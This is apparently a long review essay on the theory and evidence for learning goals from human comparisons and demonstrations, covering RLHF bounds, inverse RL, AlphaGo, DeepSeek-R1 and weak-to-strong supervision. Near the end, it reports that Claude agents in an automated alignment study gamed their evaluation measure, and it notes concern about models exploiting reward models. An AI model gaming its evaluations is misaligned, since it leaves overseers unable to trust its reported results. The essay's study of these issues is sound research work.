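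Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, give an algorithm for which the number of comparisons grows with the seventh power of the reward range instead of exponentially. Many methods compare a language model's current answers with those of the weaker model it started from, so the current model almost always wins and the comparisons hardly show how to improve it. In each round of the new algorithm, the model learns to beat a fixed opponent, and the improved model becomes the next opponent. While the opponent is much worse than the best possible model, each round gains a constant amount of reward, so the number of rounds needed grows only in proportion to the reward range. By the end, the comparisons are close to even, and the win rate responds strongly to changes in reward.

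| Largest reward difference | 1/α | 1/α² | Seventh power of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 26 | 1 |
| 5 | 150 | 23,000 | 78,000 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 485 million | 10 million |
| 20 | 485 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.3 billion |

The table leaves out constants and the other factors in each bound. On these figures, the seventh power is smaller than 1/α² once the difference reaches about 7, but smaller than 1/α only once it reaches about 22.

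In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model, Chen and colleagues found that a model trained against its original version was winning 89% of the time by the third round, although its rewards barely improved between the second and third rounds. Their full algorithm had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods. A reward model made the judgements in both training and testing. In this experiment, an exponential improvement in the worst-case bound thus raised the win rate by less than one percentage point.

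Wang and colleagues conjectured that a local slope could replace the worst-case one. Theorists have since shown this for bandits, single-step problems in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a set of options. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) uses the slope at the true parameters instead of the smallest slope over all allowed parameters. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) identifies the worst-case slope as a common source of exponential factors in earlier bounds. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 30 options and 2,000 rounds, a method without the exponential factor lost less reward than methods with it. The exponential factor therefore appears to come mostly from uninformative comparisons, which a good algorithm can avoid as its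 options improve.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

More comparisons do not always help. Wang and colleagues give an example in which a person who never makes a mistake prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, and outcome 2 to outcome 3. The rewards might be 0.5, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −0.5. Suppose the agent has to choose between outcome 2 for certain and an even gamble between outcomes 1 and 3. The gamble is worth −0.25 under the first set of rewards and 0.25 under the second. The person's answers show the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, so the agent cannot tell which choice is better. A wrong choice loses 0.25 in expected reward, a sixth of the range from worst to best.

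A noisy person's choices reveal how far apart the rewards are, but only to an agent that knows σ, the curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. In a second example, people choose outcome 1 over outcome 2 70% of the time, 2 over 3 80% of the time, and 1 over 3 90.3% of the time. The logistic curve fits these figures with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386, and another curve, which Wang and colleagues construct, fits them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and outcome 3 otherwise is worth −0.024 under the first set of rewards and 0.005 under the second, so it is better than a certain outcome 2 only under the second. The paper prints the two probabilities the other way round, which makes the gamble worse than outcome 2 under both sets, but the proof works once they are swapped. The wrong choice loses only about 1% of the reward range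 here, much less than in the first example.

Both problems ease if people can compare groups of attempts. Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, assume a person who sees two batches of attempts and always picks the one with the higher average reward. In one of their examples, with numbers filled in for their symbols, a safe action always earns 1. A risky action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and earns 0.9 the rest of the time, so it is worth 1.81 on average. Someone who compares single attempts will prefer the safe action 90% of the time. If each batch holds seven attempts, the risky batch contains at least one 10 with probability 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52. One 10 is enough to give it the higher average, so the person now picks the better action slightly more than half the time.

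Zhang and colleagues' algorithm uses such answers to find the best action in each state without estimating a reward. They conclude that RLHF is "not significantly harder than classic RL" in terms of samples. Their bound grows with the cube of the number of actions, while a comparable bound for standard RL grows linearly, and it is also multiplied by the batch size. With five actions and batches of seven, these two differences multiply the bound by 175. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) also averages over batches, and it works when σ is unknown, provided that σ always rises with the reward difference and is symmetric between the two sides.

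People's preferences may also not fit any reward function, as when someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In such cases, Wang and colleagues look for a policy that people prefer at least half the time to any other policy. In this example, that policy picks X, Y or Z at random with equal probability. Such a policy always exists, and an agent can find it by playing two copies of itself against each other, with the person's preference as the reward. If people judge only the final state, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, which is S times as many as standard RL needs for a known reward.

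### Learning rewards from demonstrations

Zhao and colleagues start from a fixed set of recorded attempts at a task, along with the expert's choice of action in each state that occurs. Their method uses this data to estimate where actions lead and which actions the expert takes. It then estimates the whole feasible reward set by returning an estimated reward for every choice of V and c in the formula for that set.

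The method then subtracts a penalty from each reward estimate, an approach called pessimism. The penalty is larger for actions with fewer observations, and large enough that the estimated reward almost certainly never exceeds the true one. Without it, an action that appears once in the data may look much better than it is by luck, and an agent that maximizes total estimated reward will favor such overestimated actions. Underestimating an action does less harm, because the agent can still follow a good policy that the data covers well.

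Zhao and colleagues proved that an agent can plan well with an estimated reward if the estimate is never above the true reward and is accurate along one near-optimal policy. The agent therefore does not need an estimate that is accurate in every state, which bears on the question that Metelli and colleagues left open. However, the guarantee pairs each estimated reward with the true reward for the same V and c, and the demonstrations do not show which V and c describe the person.

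The number of recorded attempts they need is on the order of

H⁴ S C log N / ε²

where C measures how well the recorded attempts cover the policy of interest, and log N measures how many rewards the estimate has to get right at once. Apart from log N, this resembles the known rate for standard RL from recorded data, which is why they describe IRL as "not much harder than standard RL". If the estimate has to cover all feasible rewards, log N can be about as large as S. A short list of candidates keeps it small, as it did for exploration.

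They also studied an agent that explores for itself and can ask what the expert would do. They proved that this agent needs at least on the order of H³SA × min{S, A}/ε² episodes to recover all feasible rewards, which is min{S, A} times the rate for standard RL. For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and ε = 1, that means at least 2.5 million episodes instead of 500,000. Their own method would need about H⁴S²A/ε² = 500 million, 200 times the lower bound.

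The upper figure is also an extrapolation, because Zhao and colleagues proved it only for ε below 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶), which here is about 6 × 10⁻²⁶. At that accuracy, even standard RL would need about 10⁵⁶ episodes. Their result for recorded data has no such restriction, so it better supports the claim that IRL is not much harder.

Stronger assumptions about the reward give better results. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and that the agent can plan in the environment. They measure the mismatch between the expert's behaviour and the agent's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how far apart two probability distributions are. If some reward of this form explains the expert's behaviour, the mismatch shrinks in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.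 Earlier guarantees gave a rate of 1/√n, so reducing the mismatch tenfold now takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred times as many. With ten features, a mismatch of 0.01 takes on the order of 1,000 demonstrations.

If the expert's policy has a simple form with d features of its own, an agent can do as well by copying the expert's actions as by inferring a reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore recommend inverse reinforcement learning when the goal is simpler to describe than the behaviour. In a maze, for example, the goal "reach the exit quickly" is easy to describe, but the correct turns depend on the whole layout.

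Demonstrators are rarely perfect, but Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* that they don't have to be. The method starts with a declared limit on how far each demonstrator's performance might fall below the best, and keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. They proved that a finite number of demonstrators can be enough to narrow it to rewards under which the best policy is close to optimal, even if no demonstrator comes near that policy. This works when the demonstrators' mistakes differ in a way that rules out the wrong rewards.

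The declared limits have to be tight to be useful. One theorem guarantees that a new demonstrator shrinks the set of possible goals if the declared limit is less than the share of time that demonstrator spends on new state–action pairs, divided by the number of pairs that earlier demonstrators visited. If earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of the time on others, the guarantee requires a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004, on a scale where all the rewards sum to 1. The limits also have to be true, because the method can rule out the person's real goal if someone declares a clumsy demonstrator to be nearly perfect.

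### One judgement for a whole attempt

People often judge only the final result, while standard RL usually assumes a reward after every step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated how this difference affects the number of recorded attempts an agent needs to learn from. If each attempt comes with one score that equals its total reward on average, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, where H is the number of steps and ε is the allowed shortfall from the best policy. The known lower bound with a reward at every step is H³/ε². By these bounds, learning from a single score takes about ten times as many attempts for a ten-step task and about a hundred times as many for a hundred-step task.

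Ren and Xie proved that no algorithm can avoid this factor. Their hard case has two actions, one state per step and no chance events, so the agent has nothing to learn about the environment, and the factor comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number. An agent with a designer-supplied reward would face the same factor if it received only the total at the end of each attempt. The factor therefore comes from coarse feedback, which usually accompanies learning from people but does not depend on the goal being hidden.

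Comparisons between whole attempts have the same dependence on H, apart from constants that depend on the link function. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that comparisons are also as efficient as scores for agents that explore for themselves. It proves that in some problems, agents with only final scores need exponentially more data than agents with a reward at every step.

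The number of attempts an agent needs to learn from also depends on the form of the goal. Suppose an attempt succeeds only if every step is right, as in a proof. Ren and Xie proved that an agent may then need on the order of 2ᴴ recorded attempts for a task of H steps, because nearly all of them fail and a failure does not show which step was wrong. Under their bound, a 30-step task can require 268 million attempts or more to come within 1/8 of the best success rate. They also identify a class of goals between simple sums and all-or-nothing success for which the number of attempts grows only polynomially with H.

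### What the theorems take for granted

The interface of Wang and colleagues relies on the true reward being among the initial candidates, because the procedure can't add any later. If the owner of the vacuum robot also cares about scratched furniture, but every candidate covers only dust and noise, the remaining candidates can converge on a reward that ignores scratches, and the interface then stops querying the owner.

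It also relies on people answering in the way σ predicts, with an independent chance of error each time. In the ten-feature example, the 260,000 comparisons consist of about ten different questions, each repeated about 26,000 times. Someone asked the same question twice will usually give the same answer, so the answers would again reveal only an order, as they do for a perfectly consistent person. Wang and colleagues raise a related doubt about ranking many items at once, because a person is unlikely to rank several copies of the same pair independently. A crowd would give varied answers, but the share of wins would then partly measure how much people disagree. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) relaxes the assumption by allowing each source's answers to deviate from the model by a limited total amount.

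Finally, most of these guarantees concern problems with few states or simple rewards. To decide whether to ask a question, the interface must find the two remaining candidates that disagree most, which is easy for weighted sums of features but has no known efficient solution when the candidates are large neural networks. Even with few states, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not know whether any IRL algorithm can use demonstrations as efficiently as possible and also run in a reasonable time when the environment involves chance.

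## The view that learning from people limits how capable an agent can become

The guarantees for learning from comparisons assume that people's answers follow the true reward, apart from random mistakes. David Silver and Richard Sutton, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), expect that assumption to fail once an agent is better at a task than the people who judge it. Collecting more judgements will not help the agent find a good idea that the judges do not recognise.

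### Judging before the results are in

Companies first train a language model to imitate a huge body of human text, and then have people rate its answers. Silver and Sutton accept that this reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but they doubt that it can go much further. Existing text does not contain the theorems and scientific discoveries that people have yet to make. Experts also usually rate an answer before anyone has acted on it, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. When these ratings serve as the reward, they write, "the agent cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater".

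One of their examples is a cake recipe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an expert reads two recipes and gives the familiar one 6 out of 10 and the unusual one 4, but people who eat the cakes would give them 6 and 9. An agent trained on the expert's scores will choose the familiar cake and lose 3 points, even if the expert scores the recipes a thousand more times. This loss is the part of the goal-inference cost that stays above zero however many human queries the agent gets.

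Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from grounded rewards instead, which are signals from the environment that measure an action's consequences. A language tutor could use its student's exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could use measurements of tensile strength. A person's report also counts as grounded if it describes a consequence, as when someone who has eaten a cake says whether it was tasty. They therefore object to human judgements made before an action's consequences are known, but allow other kinds of human feedback.

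Silver and Sutton also let people decide what the reward measures. In their sketch, a neural network takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the world and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the network, so a little human data can guide a lot of practice. Such an agent infers its goal from the user, much as Wang and colleagues' interface does, and learns from experience how to reach it. Silver and Sutton hope this feedback would correct a bad reward, such as one that counts only paperclips, before it did great damage, but they say nothing guarantees perfect alignment.

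They concede that earlier agents trained purely by trial and error did well in games and simulators with a precise reward but did not progress to open-ended tasks. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence through RL. It raised $1.1 billion at a $5 billion valuation in April 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

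### Copying, judging and inferring a goal

How much learning from people limits an agent depends on what it learns from them. An agent that copies their actions is limited to roughly their level of skill. It may do slightly better by averaging out their occasional slips, but its training doesn't push it towards actions that no one takes.

An agent that maximises a reward inferred from people's judgements is limited by what the judges can recognise. This limit is usually higher than what the judges can do themselves, since someone who cannot play the violin can often tell which of two violinists is better. Silver and Sutton worry most about this limit.

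How far an agent can surpass the demonstrator it learns from depends on how accurately its inferred reward scores outcomes better than any the demonstrator achieved. For example, even a poor chess player is visibly trying to checkmate the opponent, and an agent that infers this goal can practise until it plays far better than the player. If it instead infers that the player wants to move their pawns forward, practice will make it better at advancing pawns, not at winning.

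### Go, with and without human games

The best-known evidence against learning from people comes from the board game Go. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), early versions first learned to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing against themselves.

DeepMind's next program, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, 2017). It started with random moves. In each position, it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, guided by a neural network that estimated which moves were good and who would win. This search usually chose better moves than the network's own first choices, so the researchers trained the network to predict the search's choices and the winner of the game. The improved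 network then guided a better search.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master was first trained on human games and had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

The 100–0 result is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because the two programs also had different neural networks. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of network design separately in Elo points, a scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. A newer type of network added over 600 points, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Network design could therefore account for most of the 1,446-point gap between the final AlphaGo Zero (5,185) and the AlphaGo version that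 beat Lee Sedol (3,739).

Master is a better comparison because it used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero. Its rating was 4,858, 327 points lower. However, Master also used human-designed board features and judged positions partly by playing quick games to the end, so the 327-point gap includes the effects of these differences as well as the effect of the human games.

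In the cleanest test, a network with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's was trained only to predict moves from human games. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. This supports the claim that the demonstrators' skill limits an agent that only copies.

None of these programs had to infer its goal. The rules of Go determine the winner, so every program that practised received the true reward. Master began by copying people, then practised to win, and became far stronger than any human. Learning from human games did not limit Master to human level, although it may have made the program somewhat weaker.

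AlphaGo Zero also came to prefer some corner sequences that professionals had not known. If professionals had rated each move as it was played, they might have given these low ratings, which is the danger Silver and Sutton describe. The Go experiments did not include a program trained on such ratings.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, allows a similar comparison between two language models built on the same base model, which had only learned to predict text. The company trained the first, R1-Zero, entirely by verified-reward RL. The model wrote 16 answers to each maths, coding or logic problem, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

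For the second model, R1, the company first trained the base model to imitate a few thousand solutions written in a conversational, human style. It then used RL with verified rewards, followed by training on about 800,000 examples, roughly three quarters of which were the model's own correct answers to reasoning problems. A final round of RL added reward models meant to capture human preferences.

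| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the human-style examples | R1 after its first RL stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths, %) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (Chinese maths olympiad, %) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science, %) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions, %) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.3 |

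The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at programming contests and at following instructions, but it remained 4 points behind on science questions and 9 points behind on the Chinese olympiad. DeepSeek had skipped imitation for R1-Zero because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning restrict what a model tries. However, it attributes R1's low early scores to the small number of human-style examples. The table can't show which explanation is right, because the two models also had different amounts of RL.

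A smaller experiment measured more directly how training for a human preference affects performance. R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which people find hard to read. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language and found that this slightly lowered performance.

Despite its name, R1-Zero resembles AlphaGo Master more than AlphaGo Zero, because its base model had already learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including a lot of mathematics and code. According to DeepSeek, this text enabled the model to produce plausible solutions, from which RL could select the good ones.

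Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, later tested whether verified-reward RL does more than pick out reasoning the base model can already produce. They gave models many attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. If a base model solves a problem once in 100 attempts and RL raises this to 80 in 100, the trained model looks far more capable on a single attempt, but the base model has a 95% chance of solving the problem at least once in 300 attempts. Yue and colleagues found that the RL-trained models' reasoning already lay within what their base models could produce, and that the range of solvable problems often shrank during training. In the same tests, distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could add reasoning the base model lacked.

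*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains that training can stall because a model that never solves a problem has no success to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 16 attempts contains a correct answer only about 0.16% of the time. The paper argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this limit.

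RL may also add more when a task has several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that it had to answer by searching documents. One copy learned by RL with a reward for correct answers, and the other by imitating expert searches. The test included 100 questions in which the second search depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each, the base model solved 77 of these, the RL model 81 and the imitation model 73.

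The RL model solved five questions that the base model never did, and failed one that the base model solved. If training had made no difference, a split that uneven would occur about one time in five. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger. The RL model solved nine questions that the imitating model could not, and the reverse happened once, which would occur by chance about one time in fifty. But on 100 maths problems without searching, the imitating model did best, solving 89 against 84 for each of the other two.

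### Going past the demonstrator

An agent that infers a reward from demonstrations can become more capable than one that copies them, even when the demonstrators are poor. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) showed this with a method called T-REX, in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*. For each of eight Atari video games, they ranked 12 recordings of mediocre play from worst to best. They trained a neural network to score moments of play so that better recordings had higher totals, using the same formula that preference-based RL uses for comparisons. An ordinary RL algorithm then maximised these scores without access to the game's own score.

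The trained agent beat the best recording in seven of the eight games. It averaged 221 in Breakout, where the best recording scored 32, and 587 in the driving game Enduro, where the best recording scored 84. The difference between bad and mediocre play indicates what better play would look like. A program that copies the best recording ignores the worse ones, so it cannot use that difference to beat the best recording.

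In the eighth game, Hero, the best recording scored 13,235 and the agent scored 0. A reward that ranks mediocre play correctly can be wrong about other kinds of play, and RL pushes the agent toward play that the reward overrates. The rankings came from the real game scores, so the agent received some information about the true reward, though far less than a score at every step would provide.

A follow-up the same year, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, did not need a supplied ranking. Brown, Goo and Niekum trained a network to copy the demonstrations, then made it act at random more and more often. More random play is usually worse, so they ranked the play from least to most random. This works only if the demonstrator is clearly better than chance, since otherwise adding randomness does not make the play worse.

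### When the judge is weaker than the agent

People may one day have to supervise systems that are much more capable than they are. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this situation by letting a small language model stand in for the human judge. They trained the small model on correct answers, and then trained a large model on the answers that the small one gave, including its mistakes. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

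PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

Here the student is the large model taught by the small one, and the strong ceiling is the large model's performance when taught with correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student is right 75% of the time, and the ceiling is 90%, the PGR is 15/30 = 0.5. A student that only matched its teacher would score 0, and one that did worse would score below 0.

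On language tasks, GPT-4 taught by a GPT-2-level model typically recovered about half of the performance gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions. On chess puzzles, the share recovered ranged from near zero with the weakest teachers to over 40% with the strongest. It was usually only about 10% for reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer.

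The language results show that an agent need not inherit its judge's mistakes. But GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge from its training text, and the weak teacher's answers mainly showed it which task to do. Silver and Sutton describe a different situation, in which the agent has to discover something new. The results were also weakest on reward modelling, the step RLHF depends on.

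Later studies have found further difficulties. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tested image classifiers on pictures unlike the weak teacher's training images. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when teacher and student are close in size, which is discouraging for supervising systems far beyond human ability.

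In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two human researchers spent seven days adapting existing methods for a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

That number probably overstates what weak supervision can do. The Claude agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server and choose methods using scores that depended on the correct answers. A person supervising a system on a task that nobody can grade would not have those scores. Anthropic also reports that the agents sometimes gamed the measure in ways the researchers had not expected. The improvement disappeared in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

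### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics avoids the problem of the weak judge because a computer can check a finished proof. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Like Master, it began with human examples, learning from about 100,000 human proofs in a formal language. It then generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker.

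Through practice, AlphaProof went beyond the proofs it started from. According to Silver and Sutton, it solved new and difficult problems and learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians.

This counts against the idea that a system that starts from human examples can't go beyond them. It also fits the claim that progress needs a grounded signal, because a proof checker accepts a valid argument whether or not a mathematician would have thought it promising.

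AlphaProof is much weaker evidence about inferring goals, because the statement to be proved fixed the goal. Most requests to an assistant have no statement to prove and no checker. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful as well as correct, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could teach the model to exploit the reward model.

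## The view that inferring goals makes agents better at what people want

A theorem given to AlphaProof specifies the whole goal, but few of the things people want are specified so completely. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that designers can almost never write down an objective completely and correctly outside the laboratory. If he is right, then for most tasks nobody can build an agent that receives the true reward, and it would be fairer to compare agents that infer goals with RL agents trained on rewards people can write down.

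### The reward people can write down

*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. RL and route planners both follow this model. Under it, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its own objectives. In slides for a talk, Russell defines a beneficial machine as one whose actions we can expect to achieve our objectives. The two definitions agree only when people give the machine the right objective.

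Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives the example of social media algorithms that choose posts to maximise clicks. An algorithm can get more clicks by learning what users like or by making users more predictable. Russell argues that these algorithms do the latter, and a stronger algorithm would do it more effectively.

Hadfield-Menell distinguishes failures caused by a misspecified objective from ordinary incompetence. Better machine vision helps when a self-driving system crashes because it misreads the road. But if a recommender spreads extreme content because it gets clicks, better optimisation does not help, and Hadfield-Menell expects it to make matters worse. People give more capable systems more consequential jobs, and those systems are better at exploiting any gap between the stated objective and the intended one.

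Hadfield-Menell's dissertation proves that, under general conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete reward leads to arbitrarily large losses, because the things people care about compete for shared resources. For example, suppose a vacuum robot splits 10 units of effort between removing dust (x) and taking care around the furniture (10 − x). The owner's true reward is ln x + ln(10 − x), but the written reward counts only x. As the robot improves from x = 1 to x = 5, the true reward rises from 2.20 to 3.22. It then falls to 2.20 at x = 9, about zero at x = 9.9 and −2.30 at x = 9.99, while the written reward keeps rising.

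The comparison that Russell's argument calls for is therefore

C′ = E[ J(π_proxy) − J(π_infer) ]

where π_proxy is the policy that RL learns from the written reward, and J still measures the true reward. C′ is negative whenever inference wins. In the paperclip game it was 45 − 67.5 = −22.5.

Russell accepts that the standard model is a special case that applies when the objective is complete and correct. His argument therefore gives no reason to infer the goal in Go or formal proofs, where the objective can be fully specified. The argument is also a little unfair to RL as engineers practise it, because they rarely keep their first draft of a reward. When the agent does something absurd, they rewrite the reward, which brings C′ closer to zero. But each rewrite uses what people said or felt about the agent's behaviour, so the engineers are doing some of the inferring themselves.

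BASALT, a competition set in Minecraft, gives a rough idea of how far a written reward gets. As Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, described it on the podcast TalkRL, entrants had to train an agent for tasks such as building a waterfall and photographing it, without being given a reward function. They could write one, or use demonstrations, comparisons or corrections. The winning team combined hand-built components with more than 80,000 labelled images and a navigation policy that copied people. The runner-up, close behind, used inverse Q-learning, a more general method that learns from demonstrations. Both teams relied on data from people, but this does not show how well a carefully written reward would have done.

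### One plan for asking and acting

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah et al., 2020) compares two ways to build an agent that must learn what someone wants. In what the paper calls reward learning, one module estimates the person's reward and another acts on the estimate. In assistance, a single policy does both, as in an assistance game.

On the TalkRL podcast, Shah illustrates the difference with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. She is at the office, where the robot cannot reach her, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot should make it, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A two-stage design, with one module that asks questions and another that acts, cannot follow this plan because neither module can both make the crust and ask about the filling.

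Suppose the crust takes 60 minutes, filling and baking take 40, and Alice gets home in 60.

| Robot | Pie ready after Alice gets home | Right filling |
|---|---|---|
| Knows what she wants | 40 minutes | always |
| Guesses, then bakes | 40 minutes | 1 time in 3 |
| Asks her, then starts baking | 100 minutes | always |
| Makes the crust, asks, then finishes | 40 minutes | always |

The robot with the joint plan does as well as the one that knows the goal, so having to infer the goal doesn't reduce its performance. Robots that infer the goal in a separate stage either take an hour longer or make the wrong pie two times out of three.

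Russell gives the general reason in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Planning for the average of the possible goals, as the robot in the paperclip game did, is right only if the agent will learn nothing more about them. If more evidence may arrive, a good plan lets the agent adjust to it. Russell's proposed model therefore differs from the standard one because the machine keeps receiving information about people's preferences while it works.

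Shah describes two further benefits of an agent that learns the reward function while it plans. The agent can ask only the questions that affect its plans. A household robot that had to learn the whole reward function first might ask where its owner would hide if aliens invaded. An agent that learns while it plans can also help within a single task, for instance by fetching the mixing bowl when it sees Alice collecting ingredients. A robot that finishes learning before it acts would have to watch a whole cake being made and help with the next one.

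Shah and colleagues also proved that reward learning is equivalent to a restricted form of assistance, in which the agent communicates first and then acts. An optimal assistant therefore has every option that an optimal reward learner has, and more. Shah stresses that the argument concerns only optimal agents and ignores how to train them, which is a large omission because finding the best plan with a hidden goal can be intractable.

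The argument also does not rule out RLHF. Shah distinguishes how people train a system from what the system then does, and says human feedback can train either kind of agent. A chatbot behaves like the robot with the pie crust if it writes the parts of a letter that do not depend on the user's answer and asks about the rest.

### Learning how people play

In experiments on two games, agents did better with people when their training drew on how people play. The experiments predate today's AI agents, but they show why training only by self-play worked for AlphaGo Zero and can fail elsewhere.

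In Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, so a strategy that no opponent can beat is good against everyone, including people. Cooperation is different because several conventions may work equally well. For example, agents that learn to pass each other in a corridor by training only with copies of themselves may learn to keep left or to keep right, and either way they never collide. If 90% of people keep right, an agent that learned to keep left will get past a person only 10% of the time. Averaged over the two conventions it could have learned, the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that knows what people do will keep right and succeed 90% of the time.

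*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) found that training with a model of human behavior helped agents cooperate with people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks earn points together by making and serving onion soup. The researchers recorded people playing together in five kitchen layouts and trained a network to copy them. They then used RL to train one agent with that network as its partner and others with copies of themselves. The self-trained agents did very well with each other, but when paired with a simulated human they scored significantly lower than the agent that had trained with one. The pattern was the same but weaker in tests with real people. A separate planning program benefited from a human model only when it had the exact model of its partner.

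Later work weakened the case for human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many self-trained partners, including earlier, less skilled versions of each. It scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model that imitated human play. Training with varied partners can therefore partly replace knowledge of how people play.

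Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, and in the "no-press" version they cannot talk. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent for it entirely by self-play and found that its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had started from human games. A year later, in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin and colleagues had agents seek reward while staying close to human play. In its basic form, the method chooses an action a with probability

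π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ )

where τ(a) is how often people choose it, Q(a) is its expected value, and λ sets the weight on human habits. Suppose people choose A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B is worth 1 more. With λ = 1 the agent plays B about 40% of the time, and with λ = 0.25 about 93%.

They entered two such agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human players. Both averaged higher scores than every person who played more than two games, and an Elo model ranked them first and third. Meta then combined this kind of planning with a language model in Cicero, which negotiates in English. In 40 online games in 2022, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10% of players who played more than once.

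The agents in these experiments did not have to infer a goal, because the rules supplied the reward. They learned from people how other players behave. An assistant needs such knowledge too, because it infers its goal from people's behaviour, but the results do not show that an agent benefits from being uncertain about its goal.

### A negative alignment tax

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from language models. Alignment researchers long expected a safe system to cost more or perform worse than an equally advanced unsafe one, a difference they call the alignment tax. Some now argue that the tax can be negative. After preference training, GPT-4 was far more useful and better behaved than its base model. If methods for making AI do what people want also make it more capable, companies will adopt them without pressure.

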